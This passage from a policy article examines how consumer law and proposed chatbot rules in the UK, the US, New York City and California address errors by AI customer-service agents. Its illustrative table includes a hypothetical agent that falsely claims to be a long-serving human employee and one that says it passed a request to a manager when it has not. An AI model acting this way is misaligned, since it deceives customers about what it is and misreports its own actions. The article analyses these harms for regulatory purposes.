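General consumer law applies more widely than the chatbot rules and often carries heavier penalties. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court. In guidance on AI agents published in 2026, it told businesses that they are as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. It advised them to be open about using AI, prepare the agent to follow consumer law, monitor its results and fix problems quickly. The guidance does not require a check on each reply.

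The US Federal Trade Commission relies on a 1914 law, later amended, that forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Its staff wrote in 2023 that people should know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine. The Commission usually can't fine a business for a first violation of the general ban. But it can obtain an order, and a business that breaks the order or one of the Commission's specific rules faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

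New York City's consumer agency works on a smaller scale, but its staff and budget have been growing. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau under President Biden. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency can issue subpoenas and sue for restitution, penalties and orders to stop. It must currently make a rule about a practice before it can challenge that practice as unconscionable, which partly explains why it wants a rule about chatbots. A bill introduced on 12 November would remove that requirement. The proposed fines are the same three amounts that the Rules of the City of New York already set for any deceptive or unconscionable trade practice.

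Brinsa reports that the draft also has a broader provision, under which using or relying on a technology would be no defence to a violation of any rule the agency enforces. Utah's AI law has a similar provision, and courts have mostly reached the same result when customers or consumer groups sued.

Regulators have brought few public cases over what a business's own chatbot told its customers. A consumer association, not a regulator, brought the German action against Aesthetify. The Federal Trade Commission's chatbot cases have mostly concerned sellers' claims about their AI products, with the buyers as the alleged victims. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over advertisements for a "robot lawyer", and in August 2025 the Commission sued Air AI, which had told small businesses that its conversational AI could replace their sales and service staff.

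Regulators can collect advertisements more easily than an AI agent's wrong answers, because an advertisement is public and says the same thing to everybody. A wrong answer appears in a private chat, may be worded differently for the next customer, and often involves a sum too small for anyone to report.

### How the rules fit the errors

Disclosure and access to a person would help with some of the errors that Larkfield's agent might make, and do nothing about others.

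| The agent's error | Does disclosure help? | Does access to a person help? |
|---|---|---|
| It claims to be Sophie, who has worked there for six years | Yes, the false claim is the violation | Only if the customer wants a person |
| It wrongly refuses Ana's $80 refund | Only if the notice makes her doubt the answer | Yes, if she doubts it and asks |
| It promises Ben a refund on opened headphones | Only if the notice makes him doubt the answer | Hardly, since he has no reason to ask |
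| It says it has passed a request to a manager but has not | No | Yes, once the customer notices the silence |

Customers generally ask for a person when they dislike the agent's answer or can't get one, not when it has just promised them something generous. A right to reach a person therefore works best against wrong refusals and conversations that go in circles. But Ana has to suspect a mistake first, and she has little reason to when the agent refuses politely and cites a rule.

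The notice is weaker still. It can make a careful customer check the terms, but it does not make a false statement true.

New York City's proposal is the only one of these chatbot rules that deals directly with wrong answers. It would prohibit a business from promising customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to useless menus or giving them irrelevant or erroneous information. It seems to target repeated failures, so a single false statement about headphones might not violate it. It would also apply after the customer has received the answer.

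The city would also require businesses to compile figures at least once a year. According to Brinsa, a business would have to count the automated conversations that solved the problem without a person, and those with customers who had used the same system within the past three days. The second count is a useful check on the first, because a customer who gives up and closes the chat looks the same in the records as one who got what she needed. If the customer who gave up comes back the next day, the second count includes her. Neither figure would include Ben, who was pleased with his answer, or a customer who believed a wrong refusal and never came back.

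### The argument over stricter duties

Business groups opposed AB 1609 mainly because of its cost. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, told senators in June that the requirements were onerous and could lower service quality and raise prices. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the required response times too rigid when the limit was still five minutes.

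A fixed limit is expensive because customers don't arrive evenly. Suppose a business receives 140 requests to speak to a person in an average hour, and each takes four minutes, so ten people can handle them. If requests double in the hour after a failed delivery run, the business needs 19 people, and nine of them have little to do for the rest of the day. The final law largely avoids this problem by letting the business give the extra customers an appointment within one business day, but a customer with an urgent problem may have to wait until the next day.

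Other objections concerned the law's scope. InternetWorks, an industry group quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that the bill treated a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike. BSA's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), a letter from the software industry, criticized the bill's effect on services that businesses sell to each other. The final text excludes free services and lines meant for other businesses, so both groups got at least part of what they wanted.

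The consumer case for regulation is that automated service moves work from the company to the customer. Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026) argued that people often spend hours in automated systems without getting meaningful help. New York City cited research by a consumer group and a Columbia Law School centre, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Brinsa reports that the city also cited a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's agents are much better than those of 2023, but the gap may well remain because billing disputes often depend on facts that the records don't contain.

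Some of the other evidence for the law is thin. The Senate committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant at once. Only about 13% of all those surveyed would wait 11 minutes or longer, so most would not accept the 15 minutes that California allows. The Communications Workers of America, a union whose members' jobs are at stake, sponsored the bill. A law that keeps people answering the telephone benefits the union whether or not it helps customers, though that doesn't make the complaints about chatbots wrong.

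The fines are small for these companies. A $10,000 penalty is 0.002% of $500 million in revenue, though the total could grow quickly if a court counted each blocked customer as a separate violation.

A duty to check replies before sending them would meet stronger objections. Checking every reply would require a large staff and delay the many customers who only want to know where their parcel is. The duty would also burden small shops most, because they can't spread the cost over millions of conversations. Supporters could reasonably limit it to commitments above a certain sum and let software do most of the checking. A shop that already stores its prices and return terms in a database would need little more to run such checks.

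Lawmakers could also regulate what a business does after an error instead of regulating the replies themselves. They could require a business to keep its agent's conversations for a year and, when it discovers a wrong answer, to look for other customers who received it and tell them. This would cost far less than having a reviewer check every promise. It would also alert customers who believed a wrong refusal, who under the present rules have to find the mistake themselves.
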